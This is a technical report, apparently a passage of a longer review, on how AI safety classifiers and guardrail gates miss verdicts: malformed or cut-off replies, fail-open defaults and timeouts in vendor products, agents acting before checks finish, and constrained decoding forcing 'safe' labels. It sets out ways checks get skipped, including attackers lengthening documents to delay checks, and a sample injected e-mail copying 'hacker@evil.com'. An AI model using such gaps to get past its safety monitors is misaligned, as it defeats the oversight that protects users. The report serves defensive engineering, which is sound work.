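A higher limit on reply length doesn't help if the model never stops writing. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a readable verdict in only 43% of its replies because it kept writing endlessly. Larger models with the same kind of training usually gave readable verdicts. The figure shows that the failure can be severe, but these models don't judge safety, so it doesn't show how common the failure is among guard models.

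Short replies can also lack a readable verdict. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgements of answers from seven models, and 94.2% contained a readable verdict. The smallest model accounted for most of the failures, with 23% of its ratings unreadable. Its replies averaged 131 characters, against 738 to 3,324 for the other models, so the length limit probably didn't cause its failures.

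Models that reason before they answer add a complication. They usually put the reasoning between an opening and a closing tag, and the parser removes everything between the two before it looks for the verdict. If the model runs out of tokens while it is still reasoning, the closing tag is missing. A parser that needs both tags may then leave the reasoning in place and search it for a verdict. Suppose the unfinished text is:

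```
The answer must be in the form "Prompt harm: unharmful" or
"Prompt harm: harmful". The user wants to know how to
```

A search for the first value after `Prompt harm:` would return `unharmful`, although the model hasn't output a verdict. A parser can avoid this by treating an unclosed tag as a missing verdict.

Both NVIDIA's library and Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail remove the reasoning of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B before they parse its reply, but neither library's documentation covers what happens when the closing tag is missing. According to Mozilla.ai's *Nemotron Content Safety*, any-guardrail turns reasoning off by default. This makes replies faster and a missing tag much less likely. There seems to be no published figure for how often the tag is missing.

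### Missing fields and unexpected labels

Whether a missing field matters depends on what the program is checking. According to *WildGuard*, the any-guardrail library's documentation for the model, the library always requires WildGuard's verdict on the request. It requires the verdict on the response only when the caller supplied a response. The third answer, about refusal, can be missing without counting as a failure, because the gate's decision doesn't depend on it.

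A reply can also contain every judgement but in the wrong format. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an agent's prompt. One rewrite changed the requested output from a JSON object to a list of findings. The agent returned a valid list with correct classifications, but the scoring program crashed because it tried to look up a field by name. If a gate crashes this way, the outcome depends on its error-handling code.

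An unexpected label may be one the model was designed to produce. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can answer "Controversial" as well as "Safe" or "Unsafe", so a parser written for only the last two labels finds no verdict in a valid "Controversial" reply. The developer has to decide whether to count that label as safe or unsafe.

The evidence for missing fields and invented labels consists of documentation and individual cases, without a measured rate for either.

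### How often replies are unreadable

*AdaGuard* (2026) gives the most useful overall counts because it runs many models on the same examples. It introduces a family of guard models that judge AI agents against a policy supplied by the user. Its test sets are AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench, in which roughly half the examples violate the policy. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Invalid replies, AdaptiveSafety (of 1,000) | Invalid replies, DynaBench (of 543) |
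|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 128 | 139 | 36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 2,048 | 103 | 0 |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 512 | 25 | 7 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 1,024 | 20 | 1 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 512 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,048 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 128 | 0 | 0 |

The rates range from zero to 13.9%, and the same model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The limit on output length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because it was the same for YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard.

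Some invalid replies may have contained a correct judgement. AdaGuard, GPT-5.2 and Gemini had to list the rules that the content broke, in the policy's order, and the parser rejected a correct list in the wrong order. A gate that only checks whether the content breaks any rule could have used such a reply. The paper attributes Gemini's 103 failures to output validation but doesn't report how many were correct lists in the wrong order.

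General models used as safety judges can do much worse. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open models as judges of whether chatbots' answers were psychologically safe. The prompt told them to reason first and then write JSON. Three often failed to do so. Even with retries, the parser could read only 22% of items from Llama 3.1 8B, 47% from Mistral Nemo and 56% from Gemma 2 9B. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), one version of Gemini Flash returned malformed JSON in 153 of 735 comparisons (21%), while three other judges returned none in that part of the test.

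A model can format every reply correctly and still be a poor classifier. Three of the models in the *aipsy-judge* test produced clean JSON but caught at most 2% of safety failures. On DynaBench, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B gave a readable verdict every time but caught only about 2% of the violations, partly because it applied its own fixed list of harms rather than the supplied policy.

In WildGuard's documentation, Mozilla.ai reports a false-positive rate of 1.2% on XSTest, a test for excessive refusal. If this figure counts unreadable replies as false blocks, as the OR-Bench figure for gpt-oss-safeguard seems to, at most roughly 1.2% of the replies were unreadable. This limit doesn't apply to violating messages, for which the rate of unreadable replies may be much higher.

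### What parsers return instead

NVIDIA's parser and any-guardrail both fail closed when they can't read a reply from Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B. NVIDIA's parser returns `harmful`, as it would for a real harmful verdict. The any-guardrail library marks the content invalid and sets the `parse_failure` flag, which it also uses for gpt-oss-safeguard. It treats unreadable replies from WildGuard the same way.

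Shavit (2026), in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, describes a parser with the opposite default. The detector splits a long text into segments, asks a language model about each one, and labels the whole text malicious if any segment is malicious. The parser first tries to read each reply as JSON and then as a Python dictionary, a similar notation that allows single quotation marks. If both attempts fail, it returns a verdict of `SAFE` with a confidence of 0 and this explanation:

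```
Segment classified as SAFE.
```

The segment is still unclassified at that point. A further step replaces phrases about parsing failures in the explanations, which makes the failure harder to find. The confidence of 0 does not help identify it either, because the detector initially assigns 0 to every text in which it finds nothing malicious.

If the only attack in a long document is in a segment whose reply is unreadable, the whole document passes unless one of a few fixed rules (such as a check for encoded text) catches it. Shavit proves that, before those rules apply, the detector labels a text malicious if it correctly identifies any segment as malicious, but the proof doesn't cover segments without a readable verdict.

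If the detector failed closed and 0.1% of replies about harmless segments were malformed, it would wrongly block about 2% of harmless documents with 20 segments, assuming the failures were independent. Shavit reports that the detector caught between 92.5% and 98.0% of 400 attacks, depending on the language model, but does not give the number of unreadable replies. The evidence for the default is formulas in the paper's appendix, not code from a product.

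When a reply contains no verdict, BioFirewall's parser records null, which keeps the failure visible, but one of the project's experiments then treats null leniently. According to the paper, readers should keep this in mind when they see a low detection rate.

A parser can also fill in a default score when the reply has none. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an early prototype in which a program rewrote a judge's prompt and kept the versions whose scores came closest to human scores. One rewrite replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies then lacked every expected field, and the parser silently gave each answer a 3. The human scores were closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's frequent 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the broken prompt.

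A gate has to either pass or block an item with a middle score, so the score isn't neutral in practice. If a parser returned 0.5 for an unreadable reply and the gate blocked only scores above 0.5, every item with an unreadable reply would pass.

### A million messages

A low overall rate of malformed replies can be misleading. Suppose a service checks 1,000,000 messages, 1% of which are violating. The classifier catches 95% of violations when its reply is readable, but its replies are malformed for 10% of violating messages and 0.1% of the others.

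| | Violating messages | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Malformed replies | 1,000 | 990 |
| Readable replies | 9,000 | 989,010 |
| Violations caught by a readable verdict | 8,550 | none to catch |
| Violations missed by a readable verdict | 450 | none to miss |

If the gate passes malformed replies, it misses 450 + 1,000 = 1,450 violations. If it blocks them, it misses 450 but adds 990 false blocks to those that readable verdicts already cause. With the same classifier, the gate stops 85.5% of violations under the first default and 95.5% under the second. The better default depends on how much a missed violation harms the service compared with a false block.

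A malformed reply is a fairly strong warning that the message is violating. Only 1,990 replies, or 0.2% of the total, are malformed, but 1,000 of them, about half, concern violating messages, compared with 1% of messages overall.

The result depends on the gap between the two rates. If the same 1,990 malformed replies were spread evenly over all messages, only about 20 would be replies to violations. A gate that passed them would miss about 519 violations in total, and one that blocked them would add about 1,970 false blocks. The overall rate of malformed replies is 0.2% in both cases, so an operator needs to know which messages produce them.

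Such a gap seems realistic, based on figures derived from Young's study. For the community version of Llama Guard, the remainder was 7.4% on harmful prompts and 0.2% on harmless ones, not far from the 10% and 0.1% assumed here.

Attackers could widen the gap by learning which messages cause malformed replies. If half of the violating messages produced malformed replies, a gate that let those messages through would miss 5,250 violations, and the overall rate of malformed replies would still be only 0.6%.

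## What happens when the verdict is late or never comes?

A missing verdict, unlike a malformed reply, gives the parser no text to examine, so the outcome depends on the error handlers, time limits and default settings around the classifier.

An error or timeout often affects a single message, but an outage affects every message for minutes or hours, and a misconfigured check can fail every time until somebody notices.

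Most of the evidence on late or missing verdicts comes from vendors' documentation, which in one case includes the source code. It doesn't show how often checks fail.

### How an error becomes a pass

OpenAI's Guardrails library runs checks around calls to a language model. A check that finds a violation sets `tripwire_triggered` to true, and the library then raises an exception that blocks the request. OpenAI's *Runtime*, a reference page with the library's source code as of February 2026, shows what happens when a check can't run. Suppose a developer has misspelled the name of the model that checks for jailbreaks:

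1. A user sends a message, and the library starts the check.
2. The check calls a model that doesn't exist, and the service returns an error.
3. An exception handler catches the error, logs it, and creates a result with `tripwire_triggered` set to false.
4. The library looks through the results for a triggered tripwire and finds none.
5. The request continues, and the user gets the model's answer.

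After step 3, the only field that the library uses for blocking has the same value for the failed check as for a passed one. The same thing happens to every message until somebody reads the log and corrects the misspelling.

The result does have a second field, `execution_failed`, which keeps the three states apart:

| What happened | `tripwire_triggered` | `execution_failed` | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
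| The check found no violation | false | false | request continues |
| The check found a violation | true | false | library blocks the request |
| The check could not run | false | true | request continues |

A caller can therefore detect the failure, but only by reading that field. The sample code in OpenAI's *Tripwires*, the guide to handling violations, tests only `tripwire_triggered` in each result, so a program that copies it will ignore failed checks. In the TypeScript version of the library, `executionFailed` is optional, according to OpenAI's *Types*, so a program has to allow for results without it. The software security company Mend has a similar library with the same default. Mend's *Error handling* lists `execution_failed=True` as part of the result and advises developers to inspect it if their program needs to react to the failure.

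The `raise_guardrail_errors` setting controls all this and is false by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the default "fail-safe" and the stricter alternative "fail-secure". In engineering, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when it breaks. Many train brakes, for example, apply themselves when they lose air pressure. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term in the same sense. OpenAI's "fail-safe" mode instead fails open. The name makes sense if the goal is to keep the application available, but a developer who skims the headings could easily assume that this mode blocks unchecked content.

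Setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to true makes the library raise the error, which the developer then has to handle. OpenAI's sample program catches only the exception for a violation, so a failed check could crash it. A general exception handler would prevent the crash, but if the handler then calls the main model, the gate fails open again.

The library's `run_guardrails` function runs its checks in a Python task group. When one check raises an error, Python cancels the others and wraps the error in an `ExceptionGroup`. Programs that call the function directly won't catch this group with a handler written for an ordinary timeout error.

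### Azure's successful replies without filtering

Azure OpenAI's content filter also fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft explains, the request completes without filtering. The reply has status 200 and contains the model's text as usual, but an error appears where the filter's results belong:

```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
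    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

Microsoft tells developers to check for this error. Its overview mentions no setting that makes Azure withhold the text instead, so developers who want to fail closed have to write that code themselves.

It is easy to write code that misses the error. Programmers often read optional fields with a fallback value, so that a missing field doesn't crash the program:

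```python
results = choice["content_filter_results"]
violent = results.get("violence", {}).get("filtered", False)
```

When `results` contains only the error, it has no entry for violence. The fallback supplies `False`, which the program treats as a finding of no violence.

A stricter program could require a result for every category before it shows the text. That works only if Azure returns those results for content that passes. Microsoft's sample reply for content that passes contains no filter details. In replies with that format, only the error object distinguishes an unchecked answer from one that passed.

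The error may also appear in the wrong field. In a post on Microsoft Tech Community's *content filter* page, which collects forum threads and articles, an Azure user describes a blocklist containing a Cantonese term for self-harm that stopped prompts with the term but not answers. A reply from January 2025 shows the error in a field called `content_filter_result`, without the final "s", while the documented field, `content_filter_results`, is empty. A program that looks for the error only in the documented field would find none and treat the answer as having been filtered. An introductory article on the same page gives Microsoft's advice with the singular name, so checking both fields is prudent.

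This is one user's report, and Microsoft may have fixed the problem since. In the same reply, the prompt's results are normal, with the standard harm categories rated "safe". Someone glancing at the reply could easily assume those ratings also cover the answer.

### One second to decide

A correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the gate has timed out. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building AI agents, lets a company connect its own threat detection service. Before each tool call, the agent sends the proposed call to the service, which returns `blockAction` as true or false.

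In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers of such services, a user asks the agent to e-mail a customer. The proposed e-mail also sends a hidden copy to `hacker@evil.com`, so the service should block it. If the service doesn't reply in less than one second, the agent proceeds as if the answer were "allow". If the service takes 1.1 seconds to recognise the attack, the e-mail goes out, although the service's records may list the attack as blocked.

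Even a fast service will sometimes miss the limit. If it answers 99.5% of calls in time and a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, 1,000 calls a day run unchecked. Those calls may not be random, because the service receives the recent chat history and the output of earlier tools, and longer requests may take longer to analyse. If so, an attacker who controls a document the agent reads might be able to delay the check by making the document longer.

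Microsoft's setup guide, which is prerelease documentation, describes an option called "Set error behavior" that lets administrators choose what happens after an error or a late reply. The default is to let the agent respond, and the alternative is to block the query. But a note in the same guide says the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second, and doesn't mention the option. Microsoft's article introducing the feature likewise says the agent "assumes approval".

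The note and the article probably describe the default. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for a security product that plugs into this interface, supports that reading by stating that Copilot Studio applies the configured behavior, allow or block, after a timeout. An administrator who depends on blocking can find out what happens after a timeout by connecting a service that deliberately answers too slowly.

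Copilot Studio also calls a separate address to confirm that the service is working, but only when an administrator sets up or tests the connection. That test can't detect a service that slows down later. When the service approves a call, the user sees no sign of the check, so an approval and a timeout look the same in the chat.

### The same classifier with different defaults

Model Armor is Google's service for screening prompts and answers. When it is used with Gemini models on Google's own platform, the platform skips the screening and continues if Model Armor isn't available in the region, is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Problems with permissions or quotas instead produce an error if the operator has chosen to block violations. A surge in traffic could therefore make requests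 fail if it exhausts the customer's quota, or let them through unscreened if it makes Model Armor unreachable.

A successful reply without a block signal doesn't prove that the check ran, according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes a testing tool. The guide recommends turning on Google's logging service and counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

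LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, can call Model Armor too. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, the setting `fail_on_error` defaults to true, so a request fails if Model Armor has an error. A company that switches from LiteLLM to Google's own integration keeps its classifier but changes from failing closed to failing open.

LiteLLM applies the same caution to attachments that it can't send for screening. One sample error is for a file of 5,242,880 bytes, which exceeds Model Armor's limit of 4,194,304. By default, LiteLLM also blocks requests that link to a file instead of including it, because the file's contents never reach the gateway. An operator can let linked files through unscanned and still fail closed when Model Armor returns an error.

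Each Mistral guardrail has a `block_on_error` setting. When it is true and the moderation service fails, the caller receives error code 3201 and a message that the evaluation failed. The `action` field contains "block", as it would for a real violation, so a program has to read the error to tell the two apart. The error's type is `invalid_request_error`, which could lead an engineer to look for a mistake in the request. All of Mistral's samples set `block_on_error` to true, but the guide doesn't give the default, so setting the value explicitly is safest. The guide also doesn't show the reply when a request passes after a failed check.

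AWS describes a pattern for using Amazon Bedrock's guardrails in which the developer's agent program calls the guardrail on the user's message, on a tool's parameters before the tool runs, and on the tool's results. If one of those calls fails, the outcome depends on how the program and the agent framework handle the exception.

Defaults also change between versions. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation of the AISIX gateway, the `fail_open` setting defaulted to true until version 0.11.0 and has defaulted to false since. If a configuration file omits the setting, the gateway used to let requests through during an outage, but after the upgrade it blocks them. AISIX also extended `fail_open` to its built-in keyword and personal-data checks, where it previously had no effect. If an operator had already set it to true on one of these checks, the upgrade makes that check let through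 content that the gateway can't read.

The table summarises what vendors document for checks that fail to run.

| Product | Default | Setting that changes it | Can "passed" be told from "not checked"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | continue | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | yes, from `execution_failed` |
| Mend's library | continue | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` | yes, from `execution_failed` |
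| Azure OpenAI filter | continue | none given | yes, from the error object, if the program looks in the right field |
| Copilot Studio threat detection | allow the tool call | "Set error behavior" | not by the user in the chat |
| Model Armor through Google's platform | continue after an outage or internal error | none given | not reliably from the reply; Google's logs may show it |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | block | `fail_on_error: false` | yes by default, because an unchecked request fails |
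| Mistral guardrails | not stated | `block_on_error` | yes if it blocks; not documented if it passes |
| AISIX 0.11.0 and later | block | `fail_open: true` | usually, from the bypass reason in the usage record |

The last row includes "usually" because AISIX doesn't record every gap. When it lets a request through after a failed check, it stores a reason such as `lakera_timeout` or `bedrock_5xx`. If that field is empty, the gateway may still have left some text unscreened, because some routes scan partly decoded text without recording a failure.

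### Checks that never start

The failures described so far produce an error or a timeout that the software can record. Some configuration mistakes produce neither, because the software never tries to run the check.

In OpenAI's Guardrails library, each check applies to one type of content, such as plain text. If no check matches the type that the caller specifies, the library returns an empty list, so a program that searches the list finds neither violations nor `execution_failed`. The library does raise an error for invalid settings when it loads a check and for missing context before it runs one, whatever the value of `raise_guardrail_errors`.

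AISIX accepts a guardrail that isn't attached to any model, user group or other scope, and such a guardrail checks nothing. This can happen by accident, because deleting a model also deletes its guardrail attachments. The gateway logs a single warning. Routing can also cause requests to skip a guardrail. If an operator attaches a guardrail to model *m* and then places *m* in group *g*, requests addressed to *g* skip the guardrail even when *m* answers them.

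Microsoft says Copilot Studio skips external threat detection for its older "classic" agents. Google's integration doesn't screen prompts with uploaded documents such as PDFs, so an operator has to send those to Model Armor separately.

Google's rules of precedence could also leave a request without any filter. When a request specifies a Model Armor template (a saved set of filter settings), the platform doesn't apply its built-in safety filters. If Model Armor is then unreachable, the platform skips it too. Google Cloud doesn't document whether the built-in filters apply in that case.

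A check can also run and reach the right verdict without blocking anything. Google's project-wide "floor settings" start in an inspect-only mode when an operator turns them on with the documented command. A template in an individual request overrides them, so despite the name they don't guarantee a minimum. Mend's library likewise raises alerts by default and blocks only if the developer changes a setting. These modes are useful for testing a new policy on real traffic, but someone has to remember to switch to blocking afterwards.

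A similar mistake can happen in Pydantic's framework for building agents, where a guard function should return true to allow content and false to block it. If the function instead returns a classifier's label, such as `'unsafe'`, the content passes, for the same reason as with Databricks' `is_safe`. Pydantic's software currently issues a warning when this happens, and a future release will raise an error.

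### Text that appears before its verdict

Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. The program can hold each piece of text until it passes a check, or display the text immediately and check it afterwards. Holding text back makes the answer appear more slowly and in larger chunks.

Azure and Amazon Bedrock both hold text back by default. Bedrock collects one or more pieces of the answer and applies its policies before sending them on, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Both services also offer an asynchronous mode. Azure's version returns the text at once and runs the filter separately, according to Microsoft's *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*. Microsoft warns customers that this mode trades safety for speed.

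Some developers may make that trade-off while trying to fix slow streaming. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, lists the asynchronous filter as a solution that users have reported.

With the asynchronous filter, Azure sends the results separately from the text and uses character positions to show which part of the text they cover. The field `check_offset` gives the position up to which the filter has finished. All positions count from the start of the prompt, so the length of the prompt matters:

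u = p + n − c

Here p is the length of the prompt, n is the number of answer characters on the screen, c is the latest `check_offset`, and u is the number of characters the user can see but the filter hasn't finished checking. If the prompt has 44 characters, the screen shows 300 characters of the answer and `check_offset` is 198, then u is 146. A developer who forgets to include the prompt's length would get 102.

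Azure can send the last filter results after the message in which `finish_reason` is `stop`, so a program that stops reading there can miss them. Waiting for u to reach zero doesn't work either. In one example stream, the final `check_offset` is 506, although the accompanying results cover text up to position 571. The program has to keep reading until the stream closes, then check the range that the results cover.

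Holding text back can also fail, because a long answer may exceed the memory set aside for it. For guardrails with adjustable buffers, AISIX holds up to 262,144 bytes by default and blocks an answer that exceeds the limit. An operator can choose to have the text released unscanned instead. AISIX doesn't record this as a bypass, because the operator chose the behavior.

Gateways can also display text too early. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the documentation for a gateway plug-in that uses Google's classifier, warns that unsafe content may appear briefly before the plug-in ends the stream. That may be tolerable for a rude remark, but a user can copy a password or a set of dangerous instructions in a few seconds.

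### Agents that act while the check is running

A program can remove text from a screen, but it often can't undo an agent's actions. A GitHub developer, rach (2025), raised this problem with version 0.0.7 of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*. The library started the input guardrail and the agent's first step at the same time. In rach's example, the agent has access to a file system, and the guardrail should prevent it from deleting files.

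Suppose the agent deletes a file after 0.9 seconds and the guardrail reaches its verdict after 1.2 seconds:

| Time | Guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | starts checking the request | starts working on the request |
| 0.9 s | still checking | deletes the file |
| 1.2 s | finds a violation and raises an exception | stops |

The guardrail gave the right verdict, and the log shows that it triggered. Someone who reads only the log would probably conclude that the guardrail prevented the deletion.

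A maintainer replied that the behavior was intended and documented, and that developers could run a check beforehand in ordinary Python code. A user of version 0.1.0 later saw tools run after the guardrail had raised its exception. The library now has a `run_in_parallel` setting, which is true by default. If a developer sets it to false, the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished.

OpenAI now recommends blocking mode when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel mode when speed matters more. An agent that can send e-mail, delete files or spend money seems to need blocking mode, unless something else checks its actions before they happen.

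Tool guardrails can do that. They belong to a particular tool and run every time the agent calls it. According to OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version, they can reject a call before the tool runs. This protects the file in rach's example even if the agent has already started. An output guardrail would come too late. It also runs only for the last agent in a workflow, so if one agent gathers information and hands it to another, no output guardrail checks what the first one wrote.

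OpenAI's separate Guardrails library offers a similar choice. Its "preflight" and "input" checks both examine the user's input, but preflight checks finish before the call to the main model begins, whereas input checks run alongside it.

### Public reports of missing filters

Two user reports come close to a public incident in which a safety filter was silently absent. In one, the Azure user's blocklist was never applied to the model's answers. The user noticed because they tested whether the model could write a specific term. The unfiltered answer happened to be harmless because the model interpreted the term as a reference to clapping.

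The other is a question on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and support site, about a content filter that worked when the user called a model directly but apparently not when an agent called the same model. The reply says other users had described very similar problems and Microsoft was checking with its product team. It suggests using a newer version of the platform or applying a separate filter in the meantime.

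Neither report establishes the cause, how long the filter was missing or whether harmful content reached anyone. Outsiders would rarely notice such a gap, because an unchecked answer normally looks like a checked one. The operator has better evidence in its logs, but may have no reason to look at them until somebody complains.

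## Does forcing the output into a fixed schema solve the problem?

Constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that fit a fixed format, prevents most malformed replies. But it also forces a verdict when the model has no judgement to give, and that verdict can be `safe` when the model would otherwise have refused to answer.

### How the software forces a verdict

Suppose a developer wants a verdict with two fields. The developer writes a schema, a description of the permitted JSON, which allows these values:

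- `verdict`: `safe` or `unsafe`
- `category`: `none`, or a code from `S1` to `S14`

The software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next at any point in the reply. It then builds the reply one token at a time:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero. This is called masking.
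3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the reply and goes back to the first step, until the JSON object is complete.

Much of the reply leaves no choice. It has to begin with `{"verdict": "`, however improbable the model finds those characters. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the second and third steps as a formula:

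P′(t) = P(t) / Z if the grammar allows token t, and 0 otherwise

Here P(t) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the sum of P over all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a guard model is about to generate the value of `verdict`. It puts 90% of its probability on a token that would start a refusal, such as "I can't assess this message", 6% on `safe` and 4% on `unsafe`, so Z is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

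| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of a refusal | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| `safe` | 0.06 | yes | 0.60 |
| `unsafe` | 0.04 | yes | 0.40 |

If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it returns `safe` 60% of the time. If it always picks the most probable token, it returns `safe` every time. Either way, the parser receives a valid verdict with no trace of the refusal.

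Whether this makes the gate safer depends on its default. Suppose the message is violating, the software picks tokens at random, and the parser recognizes a refusal as a missing verdict. The message then passes with these probabilities:

| | Gate fails closed | Gate fails open |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained reply | 6% | 96% |
| Constrained reply | 60% | 60% |

Constrained decoding helps the gate that fails open, but makes the gate that fails closed ten times as likely to pass this message.

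Z is the total label probability that a program should check when it reads probabilities directly, so a low Z is a warning here too. The software has to record Z before rescaling. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, calculate probabilities over the whole vocabulary before masking anything, so a gate built that way could log Z with each verdict.

### Verdicts the model would have qualified

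Masking can also change the balance between the two labels, because it looks at one token at a time. Suppose a guard model gives `safe` 60% and `unsafe` 40%, but after `safe` it would nearly always continue, as in "safe only in a laboratory". It gives the closing quotation mark a probability of 10% after `safe` and 95% after `unsafe`. In unconstrained text, the probabilities of the two complete verdicts are:

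- `safe`: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06
- `unsafe`: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

Without constraints, 86% of the model's valid verdicts would be `unsafe`. Constrained decoding instead returns `safe` 60% of the time, because the software has already chosen the label before the model can add the qualification, and then allows only the closing quotation mark.

*AdapTrack* (2025) defines a better target, in which any two valid replies keep the ratio of probabilities they have without the constraint (here, 6 to 38). Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that sampling exactly from that distribution is intractable in general, so researchers use approximations. With a short list of labels, though, a program can calculate the probability of each complete label, including the probability that the answer ends there. Cook and Song tested this on ordinary classification tasks and got the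 same average accuracy (72.3%) as with token-by-token masking, so the problem may be rare in practice.

### What the schema guarantees

*ChopChop* (2025), a paper on programmable constrained decoding, calls a decoder sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint. A finished reply from a sound decoder therefore has no missing brackets and no labels outside the schema.

A fixed schema does not guarantee a complete reply. If the model reaches its token limit partway through the object, the grammar guarantees only that the text so far could be continued into a valid one. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of this feature for Claude models, warns that such a reply may not match the schema and that its `stop_reason` field will be `max_tokens`. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate value for a reply that fills the model's context window, the maximum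 amount of text it can handle at once. The parser should therefore check why the model stopped before it looks for a verdict.

OpenAI's older "JSON mode" enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. According to *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to the newer, stricter feature, a model in JSON mode may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON.

Providers also leave some parts of a schema unenforced:

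- **Capitalization.** Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capital letters in a label. The change typically affects a word after a space, so a model could return `Needs Review` where the schema has `Needs review`. The response completes with no error, and an exact comparison then finds no matching label.
- **Number ranges.** Anthropic's decoder doesn't enforce minimum and maximum values. Some of its software libraries check them afterwards. Without such a check, a score that should lie between 0 and 1 could arrive as 5, meaning 5%, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 would block a harmless message. OpenAI enforces ranges for its standard models but not for fine-tuned ones, which matters to a company that has trained its own classifier.

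Compiling the grammar also takes time. Anthropic says the first request with a new schema is slower, and that it stores the compiled grammar for 24 hours after the last use. A check that runs less than once a day could therefore be slow every time. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two open-source tools. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex schema. If a gate allows its classifier one second, the first verdict with Outlines could arrive too late and be treated as missing. Once generation starts, constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary decoding. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), which compared several such tools, found that it can speed up generation by 50%.

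Schema enforcement by a provider doesn't always produce readable JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared three hosted models with and without enforcement on 115 audio-based tasks. With enforcement, the share of replies that passed the JSON check rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. Depending on the model, 4% to 19% of replies still failed the check with enforcement on, and a developer who had removed error handling would have left those failures unhandled. These figures don't separate refusals and cut-off replies from other failures.

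### A way to say "cannot judge"

The two-field schema has no value for a message that the model can't classify, such as one in a language the model handles badly or an empty string that the program sent by mistake. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema, so it may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the task.

One remedy is a third label:

- `verdict`: `safe`, `unsafe` or `cannot_judge`

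OpenAI also accepts null, JSON's empty value, as an alternative to text in a field. Adding `cannot_judge` to the schema doesn't automatically capture the 90% in the earlier example, because that probability was on "I" and the new label starts with a different token. The prompt therefore has to specify when the model should use the extra value.

The gate then needs a branch for the new label. Otherwise, code that blocks only on `unsafe` will pass everything the model abstained on.

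### Refusals outside the schema

OpenAI and Anthropic let a refusal override the schema, so the model doesn't have to express the refusal as a label. The two companies report refusals differently.

OpenAI puts the refusal in a field of its own, called `refusal`. In a sample from OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the launch announcement, the relevant part looks like this:

```json
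"message": {
  "role": "assistant",
  "refusal": "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request."
},
"finish_reason": "stop"
```

The value `stop` normally means the model finished its answer, so a program that checks only `finish_reason` will look for the verdict in `content`, which is missing here.

Anthropic instead sets `stop_reason` to `refusal`. The request still returns status 200, and the text may not match the schema. In its table of stop reasons, Anthropic advises callers to retry on a fallback model. For a safety gate, that model should be at least as good a classifier as the first.

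With either service, the gate can recognize the refusal as a missing verdict if its code checks for one. When an operator runs an open guard model with a constrained-decoding library, the library masks the refusal and returns a label unless the schema or the surrounding code gives the model a way to decline. Moving a classifier from a hosted service to the company's own servers could therefore turn visible refusals into `safe` verdicts, even if the prompt and schema stay the same.

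A model may refuse without filling in the `refusal` field. In *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users discuss refusals that left the field empty. One participant complains that, from the documentation, the field seems meant to work for all calls, not just those with a schema. This is weak evidence, and the behavior may have changed, but it would be unwise to treat an empty `refusal` field as proof that the model gave a judgement.

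### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Developers often add a field for an explanation to the schema. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. An explanation that comes after the verdict can at most justify it.

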